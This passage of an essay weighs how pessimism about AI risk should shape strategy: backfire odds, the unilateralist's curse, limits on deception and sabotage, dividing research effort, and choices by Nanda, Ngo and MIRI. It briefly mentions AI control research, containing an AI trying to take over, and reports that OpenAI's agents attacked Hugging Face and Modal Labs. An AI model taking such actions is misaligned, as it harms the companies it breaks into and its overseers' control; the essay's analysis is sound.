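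Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. She can leave Mr Topaz to fail and help a more promising project, because both projects exist in the same world. A pessimist about alignment can't move to a more promising world, and can only choose work that will be useful if this world turns out to be more promising than it seems.

Coral's example also shows that a small chance of being wrong can matter a lot. She has never met Mr Topaz and admits that Amber may have described him inaccurately. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged him and his project really has a 15% chance of success. Her help would then raise his overall chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly 800 times as much as if she were certainly right. She may still have better uses for her time. But if people think humanity's chance of survival is one in a million, most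 of the value of their work probably comes from the possibility that they are mistaken.

### When the bold project can do harm

Mistaken pessimism is especially harmful when it leads someone to do something dangerous. In the earlier comparison, Project A was certain to double the odds of survival, while Project B had a 10% chance of multiplying them by 100 and otherwise did nothing. Now suppose that B also has a 30% chance of backfiring and dividing the odds by 20, which leaves a 60% chance that it changes nothing.

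If the chance of survival is 1%, success raises it to 50.3% and a backfire lowers it to about 0.05%. The overall chance with B is 0.1 × 50.3% + 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.05%, or 5.6%. If the chance of survival is 50%, success raises it to 99% and a backfire lowers it to 4.8%. The overall chance with B is then 41.3%, so the team would do better to do nothing.

| Chance of survival before | After Project A | After Project B, if it can't backfire | After Project B, if it can |
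|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 41.3% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 91.0% | 73.3% |

The risk of a backfire hardly matters when humanity's starting chance is 1%, because it subtracts only 0.3 percentage points. At 50%, it subtracts 13.6 points. Above a starting chance of about 26%, B is worse than doing nothing. People who agree on the facts about B can therefore disagree about whether it would help or hurt, just because they disagree about humanity's chances without it.

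Suppose someone doesn't know whether the chance of survival is 1% or 50%. If it is 1%, choosing B over A raises it by 3.7 percentage points, but if it is 50%, choosing B lowers it by 25.3. The expected gain and loss balance when she gives the better case a probability of 3.7/(3.7 + 25.3), or about 13%. Her overall chance of survival is then about 7%, so her p(doom) is about 93%. If she is less pessimistic than that, she should choose A, the incremental project, even if she still thinks humanity will almost certainly fail.

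The threshold depends on how likely B is to backfire. If B can't backfire, she should choose A once she gives the better case a probability above 25%, which corresponds to a p(doom) of 87%. If B has a 10% chance of backfiring, the threshold falls to 19%, which corresponds to a p(doom) of 90%. A person who is keen on a project may easily underestimate the harm it could do, so she should choose B only if her probability for the better case is well below the threshold.

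Omar gives the better case 18%, so he should choose Project A, which raises his overall chance of survival to 13.6%, compared with 12.1% for the version of B that can backfire. But if he could first find out how hard alignment is, he would choose B in the very hard case and A in the other, for an overall chance of 16.6%. Learning which world he is in would add 3 points, nearly as much as Project A adds. Bates also recommends spending much more on this kind of research. In the survey, the most useful question for separating high-risk worlds from low-risk ones was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

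Grossi describes how an attempt to ban powerful AI could backfire. After an alarming accident, people push for a ban and AI research loses its funding. Someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. By then, human researchers have fallen behind and their oversight methods are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led countries to build fewer reactors, which arguably also delayed the development of safer ones.

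This story is plausible, but it depends on safety research shrinking along with everything else. A ban that exempted safety research and funded more of it could leave people better prepared even if it eventually failed. Grossi also suggests, much more speculatively, that a powerful system might turn against people because they once tried to prevent its existence. Neither story shows that campaigning for a ban is a mistake, but someone comparing it with other work should consider what happens if the ban fails.

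Incremental work can also go wrong, and some critics think that even alignment research could make a failure worse. Project A's guaranteed benefit is a simplification, and a fair comparison has to include the possible harms of both projects. Still, an attempt to change the whole situation at once can often do damage in more ways.

### When the most desperate person decides

When many people can each take a risky step, one of them may take it even if nearly all the others think it is a bad idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if that estimate is positive, so the most favourable estimate in the group determines whether the action is taken.

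Suppose an action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of people's errors in estimating it. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one person thinks so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

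The person who most favors a risky attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe will often be the one most pessimistic about humanity's chances. The version of Project B that can backfire looks better than doing nothing to anyone who puts the chance of survival below about 26%. Suppose the best estimate from all the available evidence would be 50%, and ten groups make their own estimates, with about two-thirds of such estimates falling between 27% and 73%. If the errors in log odds are independent and normally distributed, each group has a 14% chance of being pessimistic enough to start Project B. The chance that at least one group starts it, with consequences for everyone, is about 78%.

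If the ten groups averaged their log odds before anyone acted, they would have less than a one in a thousand chance of starting Project B by mistake. Real groups would gain less, because their errors are not independent. But a group about to act on an unusually high p(doom) should at least ask why the others haven't acted.

The curse applies to optimists too. If several companies could build a dangerous system, the one most confident in its safety methods may build it first. The reverse problem arises when an action needs everyone's cooperation, because the person with the lowest opinion of it can prevent it. For example, a voluntary pause in AI development could collapse because one developer thinks it is pointless.

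Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Two of the three ways they describe are sharing evidence and reasoning before deciding and, if people can't talk to each other, requiring a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors are equally spread out, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

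They can also leave the decision to a law, a vote or some other agreed procedure, even if they still disagree with the result. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers, and they settled on safety guidelines at a conference the next year. A pessimist who follows this approach can keep her 95% estimate and argue for it in public, but she doesn't take drastic action based on it while everyone else objects.

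The obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going for the United States. Most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures, and that a fair vote might include more people than the few able to act.

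That second reply is important for AI because a vote among company insiders would leave out nearly everyone whose life is at risk. An employee who warns the public about a danger lets other people judge it, whereas someone who secretly sabotages a laboratory makes the decision for them. The curse also isn't a reason to avoid most bold research. A mathematician who spends ten years failing to prove that a system is safe has lost time but hasn't harmed anyone.

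### What deception does to trust

Someone who thinks humanity is nearly out of time may be tempted to exaggerate how alarming a test result was, or to hide her real views to get a job at an AI company. This may help a little if nobody finds out. But if people do find out, she could get a reputation for saying whatever seems useful, which is most damaging to people who need to persuade others of a danger.

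Suppose a safety group would warn officials about 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Officials who think a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that to 64% when they hear the warning. Now suppose they also believe there is a 30% chance that the group would warn them whatever it found, because it wants to slow AI down. The same warning should then raise their estimate only to 22%, even if the group is being honest this time.

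Other groups lose some of this power too, because outsiders often can't tell one safety organisation from another. When OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it had to trust them with information about its systems. If one safety group misused such access, companies would be less likely to give it to any of them. The groups would also find it harder to trust each other. The stakes are always high in AI risk, so a researcher who believes that her colleagues lie when the stakes are high enough has to check everything they tell her about it.

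### Ethical limits when the odds are poor

Desperate reasoning can lead people to consider worse things than deception. One commenter under Yudkowsky's 2022 essay could imagine a third world war being a great thing, because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. Another replied that the war would gain only a brief delay. That is true, but it is a strange objection to a war that would kill enormous numbers of people, because it suggests that a longer delay might have made the war acceptable.

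Many people think that some limits, including those against fraud, sabotage and violence, should hold whatever the odds. One reason is that a limit with exceptions for high enough stakes never restrains anyone who believes the risk of extinction is high. Raising humanity's chance of survival by even one in 100,000 saves many thousands of lives on average. Someone who accepts exceptions for benefits of that size could justify almost any crime by imagining a tiny chance that it helps.

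She also has no reliable way to measure such a small benefit. Suppose she thinks an act of sabotage would raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, but she has overlooked a 1% chance that it discredits everyone who works on AI safety and lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point. On average, that risk lowers the chance of survival by one in 10,000, ten times what she hoped to gain. Nobody can estimate side effects accurately enough to rule out an error like this, so she can't tell from her calculation whether the act would help or hurt.

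Other people also have a claim not to have her estimate govern their lives. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that states shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It doesn't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts. She can let her own p(doom) guide her career. But if a government needs a better justification than that before it imposes burdens on others, so does she. Governments sometimes have to act on risks that nobody can measure, but voters and courts can correct a government, while someone who acts alone and in secret avoids that correction.

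Firm limits don't require any particular moral theory. A person who judges everything by its results can still accept them if a community that always keeps its limits does better than one whose members each decide when to make an exception. Bostrom and colleagues defend their rules against acting alone partly on these grounds.

The main objection is that a large enough gain must outweigh any rule. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that results matter, not effort, so people should break ethical rules for even a one in 100,000 improvement. A third suspected that people who warn about side effects are often just looking for reasons to keep the rules they like. People on either side of the argument can easily stop counting side effects once the total supports what they already wanted to do.

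Those who defend firm limits should admit that there could be a situation in which only a lie would save everyone. Most people would think that someone who knew for certain she was in that situation should lie. But in practice she would have to be right about the danger, the effect of the lie, the lack of alternatives and the chance of anyone finding out. Someone who believes she is right about all of this should at least explain her plan to a person who disagrees with her. If the plan can work only when nobody else has the chance to object, nobody can tell her what she has missed.

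## Neglected approaches and the division of effort

A pessimist who stays within those limits still has hundreds of harmless projects to choose from. If she expects the popular approaches to fail, she may be drawn to a project that hardly anyone else is working on. Whether her pessimism supports that choice depends on why she expects failure. One more person also usually makes more difference in a small field, which is a reason to join one whether or not she is pessimistic.

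### What one more person adds

Most fields have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional person adds less than the one before. The first people can take the most promising questions. Later arrivals get harder or less important ones, and they sometimes repeat each other's work. Dividing a field's total achievement by the number of people in it therefore usually overestimates how much good one more person would do by joining.

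Suppose every doubling of the number of researchers adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival. A field that has grown from one person to 1,000 has doubled almost ten times, so it has added about ten points, an average of 0.01 points per person. The next person adds about 0.0014 points, a seventh of the average. This may still be well worth a career, but that person might do more good in a less crowded area.

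Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, made this case in his *FAQ* (August 2026). He asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working to speed up human intelligence amplification. Intelligence amplification means technology that would make people much more intelligent, which he hopes would help them solve alignment or find another way to survive.

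If the doubling rule held equally in all three fields, the 3rd person would add about 0.58 points, the 300th about 0.005 and the 3,000th about 0.0005. The 3rd person would do roughly 1,200 times as much good as the 3,000th. Even if a doubling did only a thousandth as much good in intelligence amplification as in AI safety, joining intelligence amplification would be slightly better.

The size of the advantage depends on the assumption that every doubling of the number of people in a field is worth the same. Nobody has shown this for any of the three fields, and the third person in a field that cannot succeed adds nothing. The comparison is also between a single approach and whole fields, and someone who becomes the 3,000th person in AI safety can still choose a part of it where she would be the fifth.

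### Where the people and the money are

The research consultancy Arb publishes a yearly survey of technical work on AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts the work into about 70 research agendas. The largest is iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its answers. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time, mostly in the teams that prepare models for release at the big developers. It estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a model after training.

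The gap is at least tenfold, but how to interpret it depends on who counts as a safety researcher, because the teams that do iterative alignment also make models more useful to customers. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be fewer people than Arb Research counts in iterative alignment alone. Arb also estimates that, among five large AI companies, safety teams' share of staff ranges from less than 1% at the lowest to less than 5% at the highest.

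Counting papers gives a different picture from counting people. Arb lists 18 pieces of work from that year under the two main forms of iterative alignment combined and 18 under unlearning, even though iterative alignment has at least ten times as many people. Company staff may publish little of their work. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities and six on whether models have dangerous knowledge about weapons. These counts show what researchers are publishing, but they could be a very poor guide to how many people are working on each problem.

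Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of funding by approach. Arb names funders but explains in *Methodology* that it doesn't collect funding figures. Most of the AI industry funds iterative alignment. Companies also fund unlearning, as do the charitable funders Coefficient Giving and the MacArthur Foundation and British and Canadian government institutes. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models behave well, so a donor who pays for more iterative alignment may partly replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

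The review can also make an approach look more neglected than it is, because it uses only public information, leaves out policy, and mostly captures work developed enough to write a paper about. Its figures go out of date quickly too. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and at that rate an agenda with 30 people would have about 75 after five years. A student who needs five years of training should consider how crowded an approach will be when she finishes.

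### How a community should divide itself

Benson-Tilsen argues that people who choose their work separately will leave some areas with too few people, even if each of them judges correctly which area matters most. Someone who concludes that one area is more important naturally puts all her effort into it. She rarely checks how many others have done the same, partly because nobody keeps a full list. The less important area then gets almost nothing, though a few people there might do more good than a few more in the more important one.

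Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use them and never find the structure, because in this case only model-building could have revealed it.

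Kitcher represents the chance that n people will succeed with a method as

p(1 − e^−kn)

where p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose alignment researchers can either inspect AI systems for signs of bad intentions or try to prove mathematically that a system is safe. Their chances are

inspection: 0.30 × (1 − 0.5^n)

proof: 0.05 × (1 − 0.5^n)

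With these formulas, each new person on an approach adds half as much as the one before. The first three people on inspection add 15, 7.5 and 3.75 percentage points. A fourth person would add 1.9 points on inspection, but 2.5 as the first person on proof. After that, newcomers should alternate between the approaches. The best split for ten researchers is six on inspection and four on proof, which gives a 34.2% chance of success, compared with 30.0% if they all work on inspection.

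The fourth researcher can think inspection is six times as promising as proof and still choose proof, because other people are already working on inspection. Kitcher points out that this choice makes sense only for someone who cares about what the whole community achieves. If she wanted the best chance of having personally worked on the approach that succeeds, she would choose inspection too.

If she becomes ten times more pessimistic about both approaches, the fourth person would add 0.19 points by working on inspection and 0.25 by working on proof. She should still choose proof, and the first three should still choose inspection, because only the ratio between the approaches affects the choice. The table shows what happens when she changes her mind about one or both.

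| Her view | Inspection's chance with unlimited people | Proof's chance with unlimited people | First person who should choose proof | Best split of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 30% | 5% | 4th | 6 inspection, 4 proof |
| Ten times worse for both | 3% | 0.5% | 4th | 6 inspection, 4 proof |
| Ten times worse for inspection | 3% | 5% | 1st | 5 inspection, 5 proof |
| Ten times worse for proof | 30% | 0.5% | 7th | 8 inspection, 2 proof |

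Pessimism is therefore a reason to prefer neglected work only when it is about the popular approach in particular. Someone who thinks the known methods will fail on superintelligent systems has a reason to look for a different method. Ana, the hypothetical researcher who expects companies to skip the known methods, has no such reason, because she thinks those methods would work.

Kitcher simplified the mathematics by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. If they can, and their successes are independent, general pessimism matters a little. The more likely inspection is to work, the more often a successful proof would be unnecessary. An optimist who gives inspection up to a 90% chance and proof up to 15% should want six people on inspection before anyone tries proof. Four are enough with the original estimates, and three if both chances are ten times lower. So people who lose confidence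 in the field as a whole have some reason to reconsider alternatives, but once every approach seems unlikely to work, more pessimism makes hardly any difference.

Some pessimists have a specific objection to the most popular agenda, iterative alignment. Arb Research lists its assumptions, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that they will learn roughly human concepts. Someone who rejects these assumptions has a reason to work on something else. Arb labels agendas by the conditions they are meant for, though a label does not show that an approach would work. It describes unlearning as aimed at a pessimistic case and labels control "worst-case". Control tries to get useful work out of AI systems while preventing sabotage, even if the systems are misaligned.

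The advice to do what others are neglecting can also go wrong if everyone follows it at once. Suppose 20 researchers are all working on inspection, and each reads that nobody is working on proof. If they all switch, their chance of success falls from 30% to 5%. The best split is 11 on inspection and 9 on proof, which gives 35.0%. Without a shared plan, each could choose at random, with a 55% chance of picking inspection, and their overall chance of success would be 34.9%. Researchers can do better than choosing at random, for instance by announcing their plans or asking a funder who else has applied.

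### When the third person is worth less than the fifth

Diminishing returns may not begin with the first person. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have enough people, then improve quickly, and finally level off. A large experiment might need an engineer, a statistician and someone to run the computers, and none of them could do much alone.

Suppose proof follows Kitcher's formula for this case and reaches its full 5% chance with ten people. The first person then adds 0.14 percentage points, the third adds 0.56 and the fifth adds 0.74. The third person may be valuable mainly because she makes it worthwhile for others to join. If nobody follows her, the first three together will have added only about one point.

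Kitcher notes that in a large community, nobody may want to be the first to leave a popular method, even if everyone would benefit from a group leaving together. He suggests that heads of laboratories can solve this problem because their students follow them when they change direction. A funder could do the same by hiring five people at once for a neglected approach. A pessimist who wants to start something new might therefore do better to spend a few months looking for colleagues before committing to it.

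### Credit, mavericks and followers

Researchers don't always choose work for the good of the community, and Kitcher shows that their self-interest can help it. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If 20 people all work on inspection, each has about a 1.5% chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to proof gets a 2.5% chance, so somebody will. After two people have switched, nobody else gains by following. The community's chance of success is then 33.7%, which is most of the way from the original 30% to the ideal 35.0%.

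The scheme works only when many people take part. With ten people on inspection, each has a 3.0% chance of the prize and would lose half a percentage point by moving to proof. All ten therefore stay, although the community would be better off if four moved.

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were only days behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this seemingly harsh custom helps spread effort efficiently across research programmes. It is especially suitable when a second success adds little to the first. Alignment may be partly like this, since one dependable method might be enough for everyone.

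But Kitcher's prize-seekers know that a correct answer will be recognised when someone finds it. In alignment, what matters is whether a method works on systems more capable than people, and nobody can award a prize for that beforehand. Researchers instead get publications, jobs and attention from people who already have opinions about which methods are promising, which could easily draw them towards the popular approaches. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) also argues that the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments. That is a serious weakness if developers may one day rely on a safety result that nobody has checked.

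Other philosophers have asked whether a field needs people who enjoy going their own way. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists searching a grid whose squares were possible research approaches. The important approaches formed two hills, with the most important at the top, but each scientist could see only the squares next to her own. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already explored, and "mavericks" avoided them.

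Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of the simulations, while 200 followers did so in only 12%. Four hundred followers explored 17% of the important squares, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks had a large indirect effect because they helped stuck followers find better areas.

This conclusion depended on an error in the computer program. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the error made followers go back to squares that were no better than the ones they were on, and many of them stepped back and forth between two squares. After the program was corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the important squares by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks were present. The mavericks explored new squares but didn't help the followers.

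Two other strategies searched better than mavericks did. Weisberg and Muldoon had also simulated scientists who ignored everyone else and tried to go uphill. When Alexander and colleagues ran the corrected program with 100 scientists, the ones who ignored each other explored 67% of the important squares in 200 steps, compared with 37% for mavericks. Scientists who kept some distance from their nearest colleagues typically found both peaks in 37 steps, while mavericks took 54.

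Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objects that in Weisberg and Muldoon's model it would be best for every scientist to explore new approaches. She blames implausible assumptions and offers a different model in which, with one restriction, a mixture of explorers and followers does help. Mavericks may therefore be useful, but this depends heavily on how people search and what they can learn from each other. None of these simulations is a good reason to admire an alignment proposal just because it is unusual. They better support knowing what other people are doing and avoiding needless repetition.

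### When neglect is a warning

An approach may be neglected because experts examined it and decided it wouldn't work. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 20% chance of being promising, then learns that nobody is pursuing it. Suppose also that an expert who examines an idea rejects it 50% of the time if it is promising and 90% of the time if it isn't. If no expert has examined the idea, she can keep her estimate at 20%. If three experts examined it independently and rejected it, she should lower her estimate to 4%. If only one examined it and the other two took his word for it, she should lower it only to 12%.

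Even a justified rejection may not settle what she should do. If proof lost four-fifths of its promise in this way, the first person to work on it would add about half a percentage point instead of 2.5. That is less than the fifth person working on inspection would add, but slightly more than the sixth would. She may be right to leave proof alone until more people are working on the better approaches.

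Kitcher gives two examples of scientists who defended unpopular theories. Joseph Priestley kept working on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, long after most chemists had abandoned it. Alexander du Toit defended continental drift when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right that the continents move, but Kitcher thinks science benefited from having both. People with neglected ideas more often take du Toit as their model, though most rejected theories have probably stayed rejected for good reason.

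A small field also has fewer people to teach newcomers and catch their mistakes. The third person in a field has two colleagues, both of whom joined because they believed in the approach. If each competent reader has a 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, two independent readers will catch it about half the time, and 20 will almost certainly catch it. In practice, larger fields do not get all of this benefit. *Methodology* describes published technical criticism of safety agendas as somewhat rare, so a researcher on a neglected approach may have to find critics and perhaps pay them.

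### Telling an overlooked idea from a rejected one

A newcomer can start by looking for the reasons people have given against a neglected approach. If someone who clearly understood the approach has written a detailed argument that it fails, and nobody has answered that argument, she should assume the rejection was informed. She has less reason to worry if she finds only brief dismissals that all cite the same essay.

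An old objection may also have lost its force. In the 1920s, the main objection to continental drift was that it had no known mechanism, but decades later, evidence from the ocean floor persuaded most geologists that the continents had moved. Similarly, an alignment method that was abandoned because it needed too much computing power may now be affordable. But cheaper computers don't weaken an objection that a method can't work even in principle.

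She should also ask whether something other than merit could explain the neglect. An approach may be neglected because it brings little prestige, needs skills from two fields that rarely mix, or offers companies nothing to sell. Benson-Tilsen says intelligence amplification is neglected because the subject is somewhat taboo and because people expect AGI too soon for it to help. The taboo is little evidence of whether the technology would work, but the second reason is a judgement about its usefulness. He accepts that his preferred form, which would alter the genes of future children, is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. Part of the neglect is therefore justified if those who expect AGI soon are right, though he argues that they are too confident.

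He also reports that people support the idea more often in private than in public. If so, an anonymous survey of alignment researchers should find noticeably more support than their published writing shows. Similar surveys could provide useful evidence about any approach that people may be embarrassed to defend. If experts reject an approach just as firmly when they answer anonymously, the taboo probably isn't keeping them away.

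People who have left a neglected approach may know things that were never published. They might have stopped because their grant ended, or because two years of experiments convinced them the method would never work. Arb's list of inactive agendas could help a newcomer find these people. She should talk to several, since someone who left for a better-paid job may remember the work as more hopeless than it was, and someone who lost a grant may remember it as more promising.

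The most useful evidence often comes from a small test whose result a supporter and a critic would predict differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a method that works on one model will also work on a model ten times larger. A newcomer can ask both of them to write down what they expect, then spend six months finding out who is right. The newcomer loses six months instead of a career if the critic is right, and otherwise has a result that could persuade others to join the work.

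## What researchers with different odds have chosen to do

People who work on AI risk have made very different choices, and their estimates of the odds explain only some of the differences. In a dispute that began in December 2025, for example, two researchers disagreed about which research is worth doing even though both gave humanity fairly good odds.

### Engineering or science

Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that its most ambitious goal was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he announced that his team had turned away from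 ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, prefers those its members are well placed to solve, and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for the real problem.

In a comment under the post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to this way of choosing what to work on. He thought that asking what will be useful within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. Ngo also complained that researchers in whole areas of AI safety no longer try to solve alignment and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians, though he aimed this less at Nanda's team than at others.

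In the discussion that followed, Ngo distinguished engineering from principled science and wanted more of the latter. Engineers, in his sense, try to make models safer with whatever techniques seem to work, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes down. Principled science might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know it has succeeded before they have to rely on it.

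Rohin Shah, who also works at Google DeepMind, defended engineering. He thought that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from engineering, in a broad sense that includes a lot of academic science. He argued that monitoring, control and similar methods could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would.

Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo's p(doom) was below 50%. He had assumed it was high, reasoning from the logistic success curve. If humanity is around the middle of the curve, many modest improvements should each raise the chance of survival noticeably, so someone who considers them nearly useless probably thinks humanity is close to the bottom.

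Shah admitted some exceptions. A person might think that humanity is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, without knowing which. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to a world where survival is 99% likely and a 30% chance to one where it is 1% likely. Her p(doom) is only about 30%, but a small gain in log odds is worth about a twentieth of what it would be if survival were 70% likely in every world. Or she might think that people can hardly tell which changes are improvements. Shah considered such views rather exotic.

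Ngo's view is close to the second exception. He said people have to aim at something principled for their contribution to be "robustly positive", and he didn't know whether safety tests or almost any governance work did more good than harm. He thought engineering might still reduce the risk, but only with luck. Shah replied that any group in AI safety, including the scientists, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, and that engineering still helps on average.

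Suppose a project will either raise or lower the chance of survival by one percentage point. If it is 60% likely to help, it adds 0.2 points on average, and if it is 50% likely to help, it adds nothing. These averages are the same whether the chance of survival starts at 40% or 80%. Two people can therefore agree about the odds of survival and choose different work because one has more faith in the field's ability to tell which projects help and which do harm.

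Ngo could think of only one person with the opposite combination of views, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. Kokotajlo has a p(doom) above 50% but more confidence in limited changes. He had told Ngo that replacing the head of a particular AI company could move his p(doom) by ten percentage points or more, though Ngo noted that Kokotajlo doesn't regard his own work as limited in this way. These views are consistent as long as his estimate isn't close to 100%, since going from 70% to 60% takes less than two-thirds of a bit.

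Nanda's choice would look mistaken if techniques that did well on the stand-in tasks kept failing on the real problems, especially in more capable models. Ngo's choice is harder to test, because basic science can seem useless for decades before anyone finds a use for it. But he would have trouble defending it if the scientists still had no usable method while engineers kept catching and fixing dangerous failures in generation after generation of models. Ngo conceded that many of the older researchers who once pursued this kind of science had given up on it, though he thought they were wrong to do so.

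### MIRI's turn to politics

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best known of these older groups. From 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent should reason, and from 2017 it worked mainly on research that involved more engineering. At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the newer research had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In early 2024 it said that it had put policy and public communication ahead of research.

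MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. First, its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Second, officials and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it had compared them with the other plans it knew of and thought those were even less likely to work.

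MIRI's goal in its 2024 communications strategy was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. MIRI expects ordinary political bargaining to produce laws too weak to help, so its staff decided to state their views bluntly even if this lost them invitations. They also made the more modest request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development later if they decide to. In *April 2024 newsletter*, Stewart (2024) described a growing communications team and a new team for technical research on governance.

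Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI says that members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. By 2026 MIRI's governance team had drafted an international treaty. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new governance papers, an opinion piece in The Hill calling for a global halt, and a daily news service. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

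However, no major power has agreed to the halt that MIRI wants. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who favours a treaty, said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. MIRI may also be reaching many people who were already worried. The Harvard audience's mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 50.5% before Soares began to speak.

One critic of MIRI's communications strategy thought doom was less than 20% likely and objected that the organization rarely made predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. A defender answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. But another reader pointed out that those scientists also predict the climate of 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear before impact. People who ask the world to give up a technology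 should be able to make similar interim predictions.

The same critic expected AI to be very good for most people now alive, so he saw a halt as a large loss. This makes MIRI's choice depend on p(doom) much more than Nanda's does. Nanda's team misses an opportunity if he is too pessimistic about reverse-engineering models, but everyone loses the benefits of AI if MIRI is too pessimistic about it and gets its halt.

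Others doubted that MIRI was the right group for the job. One of its own staff argued that its strength was research, and that it should produce technical arguments for regulators and company leaders. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but discourage people from technical work.

MIRI's plan relies on people responding to evidence of danger. In August 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a framework for predicting how society will respond to "warning shots", alarming events that stop short of catastrophe. If several serious warning shots occur and governments move no closer to a halt, the plan will look much weaker. MIRI's pessimism about technical work will look mistaken if existing safety methods keep working as systems become far more capable.

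### Employees who want the option to slow down

In July 2026, many people at AI companies also turned to governments. OpenAI had just revealed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face and broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself.

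On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would let people slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

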